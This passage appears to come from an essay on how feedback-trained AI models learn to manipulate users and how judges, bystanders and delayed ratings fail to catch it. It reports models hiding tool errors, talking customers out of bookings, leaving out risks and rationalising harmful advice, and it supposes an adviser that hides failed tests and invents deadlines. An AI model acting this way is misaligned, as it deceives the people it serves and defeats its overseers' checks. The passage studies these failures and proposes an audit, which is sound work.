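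The filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment were also bystanders. In the booking-assistance task, the judge, a small language model, received the tool's error message and explicit instructions that hiding an error from the user was deception. It still let through many of the conversations in which the model talked customers out of booking. Careful human raters might have done better, but even good bystanders will miss some manipulation, and training will favour whatever they miss.

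Bystanders can also share the recipient's mistake. Someone who reads that the engineer has to decide tonight can't tell whether this is true any better than she can. Giving bystanders the release calendar solves that problem, but showing them the model's private reasoning may not. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to reason before answering, the models almost always defended harmful advice in that reasoning as good for the user, even though they often also showed a willingness to manipulate them.

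The other reply is to ask the recipient later, when the influence has worn off or the facts have come out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The follow-up to the persuasion experiments showed that persuasion fades. Facts can also come out, as when a traveller learns at the airport that a booking never existed.

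But the customer whom the model talked out of buying a ticket may never learn that the search failed. She has no bad experience to report, and may be glad she avoided a slow ballet. Delayed ratings would penalize the lie but not the steering, so they would encourage the same shift that the filters did. They would catch the adviser hiding three failed tests only if the software broke down.

Delaying feedback can also reward manipulation. In the action-advice experiment, part of the feedback came after the user had acted, and users who had taken the harmful action were in a better mood. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would take the action. A longer delay might have let the harm appear, but it would also have let more unrelated events affect the rating. For example, an engineer who approved the software after an honest report might blame the adviser for an outage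 that nobody could have predicted.

Long delays also make training harder. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, and training became too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour beyond what one or two steps produced. A developer who had to wait a week for every rating would get far fewer ratings, and could more realistically use them to check the ratings of a faster judge.

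For the adviser, such a check could take a random sample of approvals each month and show new raters the original message, the full test log and the release calendar. The raters would judge whether the message gave the engineer what she needed to decide, without knowing whether the software later failed. This would expose invented deadlines and missing test results even if the engineer had never complained. The raters would still disagree about a footnote, and the adviser would still gain from any emphasis that looks fair to raters with all the facts but misleads a busy reader without them.
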